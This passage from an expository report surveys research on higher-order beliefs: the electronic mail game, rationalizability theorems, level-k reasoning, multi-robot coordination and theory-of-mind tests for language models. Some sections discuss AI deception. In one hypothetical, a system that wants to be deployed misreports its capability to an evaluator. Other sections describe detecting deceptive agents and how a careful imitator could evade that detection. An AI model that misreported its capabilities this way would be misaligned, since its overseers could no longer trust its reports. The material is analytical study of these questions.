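2. If general 2 has sent no messages, none has arrived. Either the enemy is strong, or the enemy is weak and the first message failed. The enemy is strong with probability 1/(1+ε), or about 0.99, so general 2 doesn't attack.
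3. If general 1 has sent one message, it failed with probability 0.5025. General 2 would then have sent nothing and would not attack. General 2 therefore attacks with probability at most 0.4975, which is below 2/3, and general 1 doesn't attack.
4. If general 2 has sent one message, it failed with probability 0.5025. General 1 would then have sent only one message and would not attack. General 2 doesn't attack either.

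The same step applies to two messages, three messages and so on. Neither general ever attacks, even though both know the enemy is weak as soon as the first message arrives.

Both generals would do better if each attacked on learning that the enemy was weak. General 1 would get 0.485 on average and general 2 would get 0.495, instead of 0. But they cannot keep to this rule, because general 1 would rather not attack after sending one message and getting no answer.

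The automatic confirmations cause the trouble. If general 1's computer sent a single message and general 2's computer didn't send confirmations, general 1 would be 99% sure that the message had arrived, and both could attack. With automatic confirmations, every exchange ends with one general missing a reply, which is evidence that his last message didn't arrive.

*Faulty Communication*, a study of variations on the game, finds that the result still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic and when there are more than two players, who meet publicly but never all at once. It may also hold if the players can choose whether to communicate.

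### Many orders of knowledge and common knowledge

Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge. After the first, general 2 knows that the enemy is weak. After the second, general 1 knows that general 2 knows, and so on. After a hundred messages, the generals have about a hundred levels of mutual knowledge, which is like common knowledge but stops at a finite order. Attacking together would be an equilibrium if the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, but it isn't one with a hundred levels of mutual knowledge, or with two hundred.

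In the number-choosing game, the effect of a doubt at the fiftieth order shrinks by a fraction at each step down to the agent's own choice. With the generals, the effect doesn't shrink at all. If the general at one step won't attack, attacking is a losing bet for the general at the next step, who then doesn't attack either, and the same reasoning applies at every step after that.

Coordination is sometimes possible with less mutual knowledge than the generals have. *Coordination in an Email Game without "Almost Common Knowledge"* (2003) describes a variant in which a mediator informs both players in the same way. Suppose the payoffs are as above, and the mediator sends each general one message saying that the enemy is weak. Each message fails independently with probability ε. A general who gets the message knows that the enemy is weak but doesn't know whether the other general knows. The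 other general knows with probability 1−ε, so both can attack if ε is below one third. They have only one level of mutual knowledge, but their doubt about each other is small at every level. In the electronic mail game, there is always some level at which the doubt is about 50%.

An agent trying to approximate common knowledge therefore gains little from counting levels of belief. It does better to check how much doubt there could be at any level, which is easier if both agents learned the fact from a source they both observe.

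### Checking whether K orders are enough

Game theorists use a procedure to show when an agent can ignore the orders of belief it has left out. They first remove every action that is not a best response to any belief the agent could have about what the others will do. They then remove the actions that are best responses only if others take actions already removed, and repeat this step. The actions that remain are called rationalizable.

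The Kth round of this procedure uses an agent's beliefs only up to order K. If only one action is left after K rounds, higher-order beliefs cannot change the choice, provided the other agents reason in the same way. In the evaluation example, the human who can see the system's true capability needs only one round, because deploying truthful systems is best whatever the system reports. In the number-choosing game, K rounds leave a range of numbers b^K wide. In the electronic mail game, if general 1 has sent 50 messages, ruling out attacking takes 100 rounds.

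Sometimes two or more actions survive every round. For example, when it is common knowledge that the enemy is weak, both attacking and not attacking are rationalizable. Any prediction that selects one of them, such as that the generals will attack because this is better for both, depends on the omitted orders, as Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) proved in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*.

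Their theorem shows that, for any type and any action rationalizable for it, there is another type with arbitrarily close beliefs for which that action is the only rationalizable one. The action remains the only rationalizable one under small changes to this second type's beliefs. Closeness is measured order by order, so the two types may have almost identical beliefs up to the thousandth order and differ only above it.

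Suppose there is a chain of 100 types of general. Types 1 to 99 are certain that the enemy is weak, and each is certain that the other general is the next type in the chain. Type 100 is certain that the enemy is weak enough to make attacking alone worthwhile, so it attacks. Type 99 is certain that the other general will attack, so its only reasonable action is to attack too. The same reasoning applies to every type down to type 1.

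If type 100 is instead certain that the enemy is strong, and the other types are unchanged, type 100 doesn't attack. Type 99 then doesn't attack either, and so on down to type 1. In both chains, type 1's first 99 orders of belief are the same as under common knowledge that the enemy is weak. Someone who knew only these 99 orders couldn't predict whether type 1 will attack.

Game theorists call a rule for choosing among the rationalizable actions a refinement. Examples are Nash equilibrium and "choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone". The theorem implies that a refinement adds no reliable predictions if the modeller may be slightly wrong about the agents' beliefs. In that case, the only reliable predictions are those that hold for all rationalizable strategies, and the modeller can make them without a refinement.

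In *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, Weinstein and Yildiz obtain a similar result for repeated games, which were already known to have a great many equilibria. They show that for any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they could secure alone, there are types with slightly different beliefs for whom those payoffs are the only rationalizable ones. Looking more closely at higher-order beliefs would therefore not tell a modeller in advance which of these outcomes to expect.

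Weinstein and Yildiz's 2007 theorem assumes a condition called richness. In practice, the set of possible payoffs and beliefs must be large enough that, for every action, someone in the hierarchy can think that action is best no matter what the others do. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, describes this as relaxing every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs, and considers it unnecessarily demanding in many settings.

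Common knowledge of a few facts can protect one prediction and leave another as fragile as before. Suppose it is common knowledge that no enemy is ever weak enough for one general to defeat alone. Then the chain above that forces type 1 to attack has no possible last type. Not attacking is a best response whenever the other general doesn't attack, so it is always rationalizable. But the chain that ends with a strong enemy is still possible, and so is the electronic mail game.

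### When similar beliefs lead to similar behaviour

If closeness at every order up to a thousand doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, a stronger kind of closeness might. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris defined one in terms of behaviour. They let players accept slightly less than the best payoff. For a given game, type and action, they find the smallest loss players must tolerate for the action to survive the elimination procedure. They count two types as close if this loss is nearly the same for both, for every game and action.

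In the electronic mail game with ε = 0.01, attacking survives only if the generals tolerate an expected loss of about 0.51. This is the loss general 1 expects from attacking after sending one message, even if general 2 attacks whenever that message has arrived. Attacking then yields 0.4975 × 1 + 0.5025 × (−2), or about −0.51, compared with 0 for not attacking. If the generals tolerate less, the chain of reasoning starts and eliminates attacking for every number of messages. Under common knowledge that the enemy is weak, attacking survives even if the generals tolerate no loss. As the number of messages grows, the generals' beliefs approach common knowledge order by order, but the required tolerance stays at about 0.51 and drops to zero only in the limit.

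Dekel and colleagues show that if an action is reasonable for every type in a sequence, and the types' beliefs approach those of a final type order by order, the action is also reasonable for the final type. For instance, not attacking is reasonable after any number of messages and also under common knowledge. But matching beliefs order by order doesn't prevent an action from becoming reasonable only in the limit.

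*Uniform topologies on types* (2010) describes its notion of closeness as the weakest that makes rationalizable behaviour change continuously. So if a modeller allows for any larger set of errors in the beliefs, one of those errors could overturn some prediction.

For an agent with limited memory, the most useful result is about finite models. Dekel and colleagues prove that some finite types approximate both a given type's beliefs at each order and its behaviour as closely as one likes. Other finite types may be close to it order by order but still behave differently. In principle, then, a finite table is enough if it is chosen by how its types behave and not only by how many orders of belief it gets right. Chen and Xiong, in *"Topologies on Types": Correction*, later found a counterexample to another proposition in Dekel and colleagues' paper, but restate this result without objection.

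Finite types that come from a common prior cannot approximate every type in this sense, so an agent that requires a common prior may find no adequate finite model, however large. The result also doesn't help an agent find the right table. To check whether two types are close, the agent has to compare what they would do, which is often what it wanted the model to predict.

### Generals who may stop reasoning

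Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real generals would fail to attack after a long exchange of messages. He suspected that the analysis goes wrong because it uses mathematical induction, which people don't use when they reason about each other. The induction starts with generals who have sent no messages and continues, step by step, to those who have sent fifty, and it fails if someone along the way might not carry out the next step.

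In Strzalecki's model, players have different levels. A level-0 general always attacks, and a higher-level general plays the best response to a mixture of lower levels. At level 1, general 1 attacks whenever the enemy is weak, and general 2 attacks after receiving at least one message.

The outcome first depends on beliefs about levels when general 1 is at level 2 and has sent one message without getting a reply. With probability 0.5025, general 2 has received nothing and attacks only if general 2 is at level 0. With probability 0.4975, the message has arrived and general 2 attacks. In the classic level-k model, general 1 is certain that general 2 is at level 1, so the probability that general 2 attacks is only 0.4975, and general 1 doesn't attack.

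In the cognitive hierarchy model, general 1 also considers that general 2 may be at level 0. If levels follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, as in the earlier example, a level-2 player gives probability 0.4 to level 0. The probability that general 2 attacks is then 0.4975 + 0.5025 × 0.4, or about 0.70. This is above 2/3, so general 1 attacks.

The paper does not include the rest of the calculation for this distribution. At level 3 and above, general 1 thinks level 0 is too unlikely, so doesn't attack after sending one message. When general 2 has sent one message, only a general 1 at level 3 or above might not attack. Those levels make up 19% of the population, so general 2 attacks at every level. After sending two messages, general 1 can rely on this and also attacks at every level. One message and one confirmation are therefore enough for both generals to attack.

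Strzalecki proves a general version of this result. There is some number of messages after which players of every level attack, provided that high-level players don't assign too much probability to levels almost as high as their own. With these payoffs, the limit on that probability is (2−ε)/3, or about 0.66. The classic level-k model fails this condition because each player is certain of facing the level immediately below. The number of messages a player needs then grows by roughly one for every two levels, and no number is enough for everyone. However, if the distribution of levels in the population is fixed, the share of players who attack still approaches 100% as the number of messages increases.

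Strzalecki also adds players who reason without limit and know how common such players are. If they make up less than a third of the population, everyone still attacks after enough messages. Even a player who reasons without limit has no reason to hold back if they think that more than two thirds of the others will attack.

The result depends on what level-0 players do. It still holds if they wait for a fixed number of messages before attacking, or if they attack at random with a probability above 2/3. If they attack with probability 1/2, a common assumption in level-k models, no player at level 1 or above attacks. If they never attack, no one at any level does.

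Kets reaches a similar conclusion in her framework of coarse beliefs. The generals can coordinate on attacking if one of them thinks it sufficiently likely that the other has a finite depth of reasoning, even a very high one. Coordination is certain to fail only if the generals also rule out, or nearly rule out, finite depths of reasoning. That is a strong assumption about higher-order beliefs, and most analyses of the game make it without comment.

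These replies don't contradict Weinstein and Yildiz's structure theorem, which implies that no refinement of rationalizability can predict both equilibria under common knowledge and also vary smoothly with beliefs order by order. Strzalecki gets smooth behaviour by allowing actions that the usual elimination procedure would remove. This lets the modeller worry less about high orders of belief, but requires knowing more about the least sophisticated players.

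Some laboratory evidence supports the idea that people start out like Strzalecki's players. He describes an experiment, reported by the economist Colin Camerer in 2003, in which people played a version of the game several times with changing partners. In the early rounds, nearly everyone attacked, and everyone did after six or more messages. As they repeated the game, people wanted more and more messages before they would attack, until the number exceeded the maximum the experimenters allowed. They may have come to expect more sophisticated partners or thought the game through more deeply themselves.

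Unlike Rubinstein's game, the experiment limited the number of messages. A general who sends the last permitted message doesn't expect a reply and learns nothing from not getting one, so coordination can be an equilibrium even for players who reason without limit. Strzalecki also notes that people behaved differently in experiments with similar coordination games. Still, the change over time suggests that a low depth describes people in a new situation better than it describes people who have played the same game many times.

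### Extra orders among robots and people

The electronic mail game shows that extra orders can matter, but not how often they do. *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo, 2025) tested the value of extra orders for robots that have to work together without communicating. In one task, two to five robots had to gather at one of several possible goals, and could learn about each other's intentions only by watching how the others moved. Some robots could measure distances to the others, while some could measure only angles. The distance-measuring robots could also work out what the angle-only robots saw, but not the other way round.

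In the simplest version, a robot considered only its own position. A first-order robot also estimated where each of the others was heading. A higher-order robot also estimated how the situation looked to the others, and therefore how they would interpret its movements. It then chose movements that would make its intentions clear and reduce its own uncertainty. In one sample run with higher-order reasoning, a drone made small movements to become more certain of what it was seeing, then met a ground vehicle at the nearer goal. With first-order reasoning, the two ended up at a goal further away.

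Bramblett and colleagues ran 50 simulated trials for each combination of robots and goals. Higher-order robots succeeded more often, and adding robots or goals did not reduce their success rate much. The success rates of the other two versions fell steeply as the number of robots grew.

The method goes up to what Bramblett and colleagues call the third order. Their second order is a belief about what others believe about oneself, and their third is a belief about what others believe about each other. Both are second-order in this report's terminology, because each is a belief about another agent's first-order belief. The comparison also adds both at once. It is good evidence that second-order beliefs help robots that can communicate only by moving, but it doesn't test deeper beliefs.

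Part of the gain may also come from adding up the evidence for each goal across all the perspectives a robot considers. Bramblett and colleagues argue that errors average out as the robot considers more perspectives. But the robot derives the other perspectives from its own sensor readings, so an error in one reading can affect all of them. Averaging would then remove less of the error than they suggest.

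In *Unrolling social metacognition*, AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that higher orders matter in everyday life, contrary to the common view that only three levels do, as in "Alex knows that Bailey knows that Charlie knows". In his example, Alex leaves the milk out for five minutes and Bailey disapproves. Alex feels judged, dislikes the feeling and, after several similar incidents, decides that Bailey is "a downer". Charlie thinks this judgment is unfair and considers Alex a snob. Bailey notices Charlie's support and concludes that Charlie is welcoming.

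Written out in full, Bailey's opinion of Charlie is that Bailey is glad that Charlie dislikes that Alex dislikes feeling that Bailey disapproves of what Alex did. Critch counts six levels because he includes the milk itself and counts Alex's feelings about Alex's own feelings separately. If we count only attitudes towards another person's attitudes, as in the definition of belief orders, there are four, still one more than three.

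Each person in the example keeps a short label, such as "feeling judged" or "welcoming", and different people hold different parts of the chain, so nobody has to think through all of it. Such a label works like a type, which also stands for many orders of belief at once. The label saves memory but doesn't record where it came from. If Charlie hears about the milk and decides that Alex was right, Charlie's support for Bailey may disappear. Bailey, who remembers only that Charlie is welcoming, would not expect this.

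Critch also describes a real conversation with someone who felt that he had judged them. He told them that he didn't think they had done anything wrong, but this had no effect. The two of them then wrote out the levels in a shared document, and the other person realised that they thought he disapproved. When he repeated that he didn't, they believed him. He reports that similar exercises have helped on at least 30 occasions with at least seven people, but warns that he has no systematic research to support the technique and that he wrote the post in two hours.

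In *What makes social abilities sophisticated?*, Apperly (2025) doubts that people owe their social skills to reasoning at many levels. He is responding to the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who explains human social sophistication by a growing ability to think about thoughts about thoughts. Apperly considers the evidence for this explanation weak. Critch's example is compatible with this criticism, since it requires only that people attach labels to each other. It shows how a decision can depend on a fourth-order attitude that no one involved has put into words, but not how common such cases are.

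## When one agent reasons more deeply than the other

The number of orders of belief an agent needs also depends on how many the other agent uses. In a strict hierarchy, such as an I-POMDP or a level-k model, an agent can model only agents that reason less deeply than it does. When it meets a deeper agent, it has to explain that agent's behaviour with one of its shallower models, and it can become very confident in the wrong model.

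Suppose an evaluator runs the capability test from the earlier example, where deploying is worth 1 if the capability is low and −5 if it is high. This time, high and low capability are equally likely, and the evaluator assumes the system is sincere. A sincere system tests itself and reports the result, which is right 90% of the time. After a report of "low", the evaluator gives high capability a probability of 0.1. Deploying then seems to be worth 0.4, and not deploying is worth 0, so the evaluator deploys.

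The actual system models the evaluator and wants to be deployed, so it always reports "low". Its report carries no information, so the probability of high capability is still 0.5 and deploying is worth −2 on average. More reports make the evaluator's mistake worse. After three reports of "low", the evaluator gives high capability a probability of about 0.001. An evaluator that reasoned one level deeper would expect a strategic report, ignore it and not deploy.

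Bayes' rule doesn't correct the mistake because it only compares the models the evaluator already has. If the system reports "low" 50 times in a row, the evaluator becomes almost certain that it is a sincere system with low capability. Yet such a system would make about five errors in 50 reports, with only about a 1 in 200 chance of making none. The evaluator could notice that something was wrong by checking whether any of its models fits the reports, even without knowing what the system was trying to do.

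### Noticing a deeper opponent

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of this kind to the I-POMDP. Its main test is a 12-round ultimatum game between two agents. In each round, the sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything.

The simplest senders have no model of the receiver. A random sender makes every possible offer equally often. A reactive sender starts with an offer near zero, raises its offer after a refusal and lowers it after an acceptance, but always tries to keep a minimum share of either 0.1 or 0.5. The receiver has first-order beliefs about which of these senders it is facing. It refuses a reactive sender's low offers to raise later ones, but accepts any offer from a random sender because refusing wouldn't affect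 later offers.

A second-order sender can simulate this receiver and exploit it. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a reactive sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to make a low offer as any other, so a run of low offers isn't evidence against the receiver's conclusion. On average, the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on its minimum share.

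Alon and colleagues call a policy deceptive if it meets four conditions. It gives the deceiver at least as much reward as any other policy, makes a false type seem more likely to the victim than the true one, and leads the victim to a worse choice. The deceiver must also reason more deeply than the victim, which excludes ordinary lies between agents that reason equally deeply, such as a bluff in poker when both players know bluffing is possible.

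To detect a deceptive sender, the receiver runs two tests after each round for every type of sender it can model:

- **Pattern.** The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and compresses each one with gzip, a common file-compression program. It then checks whether the real sequence compresses about as well. A long run of identical offers compresses much better than random offers usually do.
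- **Reward.** The receiver simulates how much it would have earned from that type so far and checks whether its actual earnings are in the normal range.

The receiver rules out any type that fails either test for the rest of the game. Once every type has failed, the receiver knows that it cannot model the sender, but it still doesn't know what the sender intends. It then refuses all further offers, which costs both agents money. In a zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, the receiver instead chooses the action with the best worst-case result.

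This threat works because the sender reasons more deeply than the receiver. The sender can simulate both the receiver's tests and the receiver's choices, so it predicts the refusals and changes its offers to delay them.

### What the alarm gains and costs

In Alon and colleagues' example games, the alarm reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender with the lower minimum share still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and make some higher ones. It did this for as long as it was profitable, then set off the alarm. With a stricter pattern test, it set off the alarm after six rounds.

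A lower ratio doesn't mean the receiver earns more, because the ratio can also fall when both agents lose. The receiver's average earnings per round were as follows.

| Sender | Without the alarm | With the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Truly random | 0.5 | About 0.4 with tolerant tests, less with strict ones |
| Deceptive, minimum share 0.1 | 0.1 | Up to about 0.2, but less than 0.05 at some settings |
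| Deceptive, minimum share 0.5 | 0.1 | Below 0.1 except with the most tolerant tests |

So the alarm raises the receiver's reward by at most about 0.1 per round against a deceptive sender that wants to keep 0.1, and lowers it by at least about 0.1 against a random sender. By these figures, the alarm benefits the receiver overall only if such deceivers are at least as common as random senders, or if it discourages deceivers from playing at all.

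The losses against random senders come from false alarms, which are partly built into the tests. With tolerant settings, each test accepts the middle 80% of simulated results, so a random sender will fail any one test about a fifth of the time. The receiver repeats the tests every round and permanently rules out any type that fails. The probability of a false alarm during the game was a little under one half with tolerant settings and almost 1 with strict settings.

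Alon and colleagues also tried a zero-sum game with two payoff tables. One table is chosen at random, and only the row player may know which. The first table shows what the column player pays the row player.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |

The second table swaps Left and Middle and reverses the signs under Right. A simple row player tends to choose Top in the first table and Bottom in the second, so a first-order column player can infer from the row player's choices which table applies and pick the column where it loses nothing. A second-order row player who knows that the first table applies can mislead the column player by starting with Bottom. The column player then picks Left, where it would lose nothing in the second table, and loses 4. The two players' rewards differed by an average of 7 points.

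A third-order column player recognizes the bluff and picks Right, which earns it 2 whenever the row player chooses Bottom. Without the alarm, the second-order row player treats these choices as noise and keeps losing. The alarm lets it notice that the choices don't fit its model and switch to Top, which is both its safest choice and the honest one, so both players then get 0. Only the pattern test helps here, because the players don't learn their rewards until the end.

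Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect imitator would escape detection, but argue that a deceiver must eventually depart from the expected behaviour to gain anything. This argument is plausible in the ultimatum game, where the receiver's earnings depend only on the offers. It fails in the evaluation example, where a highly capable system could report "high" at random one time in ten. Its reports would look the same as those of a sincere system with low capability, so the evaluator would still deploy it and lose 5. The reward test wouldn't help, because the loss comes only after deployment.

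Detection also gets harder when agents behave erratically, because more kinds of behaviour then look normal. The same alarm can go off when the opponent reasons more deeply than the receiver, when it reasons too shallowly for the receiver's model, or when it has made an innocent mistake.

### Seeing more depth than there is

An agent can also overestimate its opponent. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, simulated the ultimatum game with a third-order receiver who expects a second-order sender to pose as one that makes random offers. This receiver did well against senders who really were deceptive. It recognised the trick and sometimes pushed up their offers by pretending to be harder to satisfy than it was.

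But it was equally suspicious of harmless senders. It needed five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for a first-order receiver, because random-looking offers might come from a sender only pretending to be random.

The receiver lost more against reactive senders. It considered only two possibilities, a random sender or a second-order sender posing as random. A second-order sender would open with a fairly high offer to look random, so when the reactive sender opened near zero, the receiver concluded that it was random. The receiver then accepted most of the low offers. Because a reactive sender raises its offers only after a refusal, the receiver never saw evidence that refusing would work. It did have a correct model of a reactive sender, but only as a belief of an imagined first-order receiver.

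Alon and colleagues suggest that something similar could contribute to paranoia. People with paranoia may reason strategically about people who are not being strategic, which differs from the common view that they reason poorly about other minds. If a friend doesn't wave back, the simplest explanation is that the friend didn't see you. Someone reasoning more deeply might conclude that the friend saw you and chose to ignore you, and someone reasoning more deeply still might conclude that the friend followed you there to upset you.

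The third-order receiver became suspicious only when it interpreted the sender's randomness as deliberate. When the researchers made all the agents' choices much noisier, it instead mistook a random sender for a second-order sender that meant no harm but acted erratically.

The evidence so far comes only from simulations. The researchers propose an experiment in which people play against computer partners that reason at different depths. They predict that people with high paranoia will reason too deeply about simple partners but do as well as anyone else against deceptive ones. The simulations only partly fit the explanation. The receiver's slowness to accept that a sender is random resembles paranoia, but its more harmful error was to treat a sender that was responding to its choices as random.

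Suspicion can also lead an agent to ignore useful information. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon describes a buyer who pretends to be interested in the item they like less to mislead the seller. A seller who expects this ignores the buyer's behaviour, and so would learn nothing from an honest buyer either.

The third-order receiver goes wrong because it is certain that any purposeful sender is exactly one level below it. A receiver using the cognitive hierarchy model would also allow for reactive senders, but would need more computation to work out how senders at each lower level behave.

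### Teachers who are not teaching

Overestimating how deeply the other agent reasons can also cause errors when both agents want the same thing. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2020) studies robots that learn what a person wants by watching them. A literal person acts only to achieve their goal, while a pedagogic person also tries to help the robot learn, for example by taking a wide detour around a flower bed to show that it matters. A robot that assumes it is being taught can learn more from a single demonstration, but it can also mistake an accidental detour for a deliberate lesson.

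The 2019 version of *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* compares a robot that expects people to teach it with one that takes their actions literally. A mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour described real people much better than pure teaching did. When the researchers simulated people using this mixture, the robot that expected teaching became ten percentage points less accurate, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

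Even after this drop, the robot that expected teaching was still more accurate in simulation than the literal robot, so the mixture couldn't fully explain why the literal robot did better with real people. Milli and Dragan concluded that people also depart from the model in unknown ways, and that the literal robot is less sensitive to these departures.

Later robotics research takes an approach similar to the deception alarm. The robot estimates how well any of the goals it can represent explains a person's behaviour, instead of assuming that one of them is right. Other researchers have tried to estimate a partner's depth of reasoning from its behaviour.

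### Crediting others with conclusions they have not reached

Two agents who reason equally deeply can still misread each other if they draw conclusions in different orders. Chalupsky and Shapiro (1996), in *Reasoning about Incomplete Agents*, pointed out that real agents don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. A program that infers someone's beliefs may therefore be wrong and have to revise its answer.

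Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2009), in *Reasoning about other agents' beliefs under bounded resources*, developed a logic for agents with limited resources who reason about each other's beliefs. They found that one agent may credit another with beliefs it doesn't have. For example, suppose Ann and Bob both know that a shipment is late. They also know three rules:

1. If the shipment is late, the factory will stop.
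2. If the factory stops, prices will rise.
3. If the shipment is late, customers will complain.

Ann and Bob can each apply one rule per minute. Ann applies the first rule and then the second, so after two minutes she has concluded that prices will rise. She assumes that Bob has concluded this too, since he has the same information. But Bob has applied the first rule and then the third, so he expects complaints and hasn't thought about prices.

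If Bob has enough memory, he catches up in the third minute and Ann's belief about him becomes true. If he has room for only a few conclusions, he may have to forget one to store another, and Ann's belief can stay false no matter how long they both think.

Alechina and colleagues propose to solve this by adding reasoning strategies to the logic. A strategy determines which conclusions an agent draws first. If Ann knows that Bob always thinks about customers before prices, she can work out what he has concluded so far. When an agent knows the other's strategy, its beliefs about the other's beliefs become correct in the limit, even if both have limited memory and time. However, Ann would need to know a great deal about how Bob thinks, and an agent usually has even less access to another's reasoning than to its behaviour.

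### Choosing a depth for each opponent

An agent can estimate its partner's depth of reasoning as they interact, instead of always assuming the same depth. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how much a mismatch in depth matters between agents driven by language models. A level-0 agent treated its partner as part of the environment, while a level-1 or level-2 agent assumed that its partner was one level below it.

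In one task, two agents repeatedly chose between two options and scored only if they chose differently. When they could see only their partner's previous choice, every pair at neighbouring reasoning levels scored the maximum of 75 points and every other pair scored 0. Two agents at level 1 each tried to avoid the other's choice, so they kept making the same one. In a navigation task with a limit of 30 steps, pairs at neighbouring levels finished in about 6 steps on average, while the other pairs took between 23 and 30.

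These results don't show that partners should reason at similar depths. With two options, each extra level reverses an agent's choice, so an agent at level 0 should also coordinate with one at level 3, but Mu and colleagues didn't test levels above 2.

Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent runs three models of its partner, one for each reasoning level from 0 to 2, and counts each model's wrong predictions of the partner's actions. One version of the agent always follows the model with the fewest errors. Another chooses a model at random, favoring those with higher weights, and multiplies a model's weight by about 0.37 after each error, so three errors reduce it to about 5% of its starting value. They report that the agent coordinated well with different kinds of partner in all their tasks.

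*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses a similar model for rock-paper-scissors. Its agents also weigh the evidence for each level their opponent might have, but each agent has a maximum depth. An agent at level 1 is certain that its opponent is at level 0, so only agents at level 2 or above need to estimate their opponent's level.

Adapting to a partner in this way doesn't save computation. Mu and colleagues' agent, for instance, has to run all three models in every round. Other proposals take the added computation into account. In *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), an agent stops reasoning about another agent when one more level would improve the coherence of its model by less than a fixed threshold. It also considers fewer possibilities at each deeper level, and never reasons more deeply than its own capacity or its estimate of the other agent's sophistication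 allows. If that estimate is right, it keeps the agent from attributing too much depth to the other agent.

*Agents That Model Agents* (2026) applies the idea to future 6G mobile networks, where agents have very little time to decide. It defines the best depth as a balance between strategic advantage and the computation required, but argues that this depth is always two. With one level, an agent can read a message but can't tell whether it is distorted, because that requires an expectation of what the sender should have said. The paper argues that a third level adds no predictions that the network's measurements could check. That may be true of these networks, but it isn't true in general, since third-order beliefs in the ultimatum game helped the receiver predict a deceptive sender's offers, which it could then observe.

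Stopping when the next level of reasoning adds little works well in the number-choosing game, where each order of belief matters less than the one before. In the two-option game, each further level reverses the choice, so this rule would give the agent no reason to stop before its limit.

Such a rule can also stop too soon. In Liu and Ziegler's game with the actions U, M and D, player 1 makes the same choice at levels 0 and 1. A player who stopped as soon as an extra level left their choice unchanged would therefore stop at level 1 and never get to U.

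## Evidence on nested beliefs in language models

A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of writing to generate text one word or part of a word at a time. Its developers don't give it a table of types or nested distributions, so researchers have to find out by experiment how it handles other agents' beliefs.

Experiments on language models can support three claims: that a model answers questions about nested beliefs correctly, that it has internal states that track those beliefs, and that it uses those states when it chooses an action. The earlier claims don't imply the later ones. A model may reach the right answer by a shortcut, contain information that doesn't affect its output, or describe an opponent's beliefs well but not take them into account when it plays.

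### Questions about nested beliefs

Most tests use short stories whose characters see different events. Here is a third-order example, made up for illustration:

1. Ann, Bob and Carl watch as a key goes into a drawer.
2. Carl goes out. Ann and Bob move the key to a jar.
3. Bob goes out, and then Carl comes back. Ann and Carl move the key to a shelf.
4. Ann goes out, and then Bob comes back. Bob and Carl move the key to a box.

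Ann doesn't know that Bob has come back, so she thinks he last saw the key in the jar. She and Bob both know that Carl had left by then, so Ann thinks Bob thinks Carl still believes the key is in the drawer.

| Question | Event that settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Ann think the key is? | 3 | Shelf |
| Where does Ann think Bob thinks it is? | 2 | Jar |
| Where does Ann think Bob thinks Carl thinks it is? | 1 | Drawer |

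A model that leaves anyone out of the chain of beliefs gets a different answer. It answers "the jar" if it leaves out Carl, "the shelf" if it leaves out Bob, and "the box" if it leaves out Ann. If all three had stayed in the room and watched every move, a model could ignore the nesting and still answer correctly, because everyone would know where the key was.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with "effective order". To calculate it, the researchers take the question one character at a time, starting from the outside, and find the latest event that determines the answer to each version. The effective order is the number of different events they find, which is three in the story above and one if everybody sees everything.

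You and colleagues also checked earlier tests. Hi-ToM, which Wu and colleagues published in 2023, has questions up to the fourth order, but only 3 of its 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of four. In 85% of the 120, the right answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question. Street and colleagues claimed in 2024 that language models had reached adult human performance on higher-order tests. Their test has levels up to six, but these count the reader as well as the characters, and You and colleagues found no statement with an effective order above three. In about half of the true statements that nest three or more mental states, the story states the nested belief outright. You and colleagues used a language model to annotate this test, so the exact figures are less certain. High scores on either test are therefore weak evidence of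 reasoning at the stated depth.

You et al. wrote a new test, HOPTOM, in which every main question has full effective order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The models answered directly in every row except the third. There, they reasoned step by step before answering and saw only the stories written as prose, not the dialogues.

| | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
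| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Average of four models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Average with step-by-step reasoning | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The small rise at the fifth order probably doesn't mean the models reason better there. In HOPTOM, as in the story of the key, the longest chain leads back to one of the earliest events, so a model that simply names an early location may be right.

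Models score much higher when they reason before answering. When You and colleagues switched on the models' extended thinking, average accuracy rose to 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth. The low scores for direct answers are therefore partly due to how little computation the models could do before answering.

The answer format matters even more for Claude Opus 5.5, which got 34% of all the prose-story questions right when it had to write its own answer but 92% when it could choose from seven options. You et al. point out that options can give clues or let a model eliminate wrong answers. But the wrong options were other places that the story mentions for the same object, and GPT-6 Sol improved only from 55% to 58% when given options. Opus 5.5 is probably better at reasoning about nested beliefs than its open answers suggest. The models' ranking certainly depends on the format.

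The comparison with people is rough because the twenty participants read three stories each and could not go back to them, whereas the models had the full text. People gave 4 correct answers out of 60 (7%) on fourth-order questions. They got 42% right on control questions, which also named four characters but allowed a shortcut. This supports the idea that older tests overstated how deeply people, as well as models, reason.

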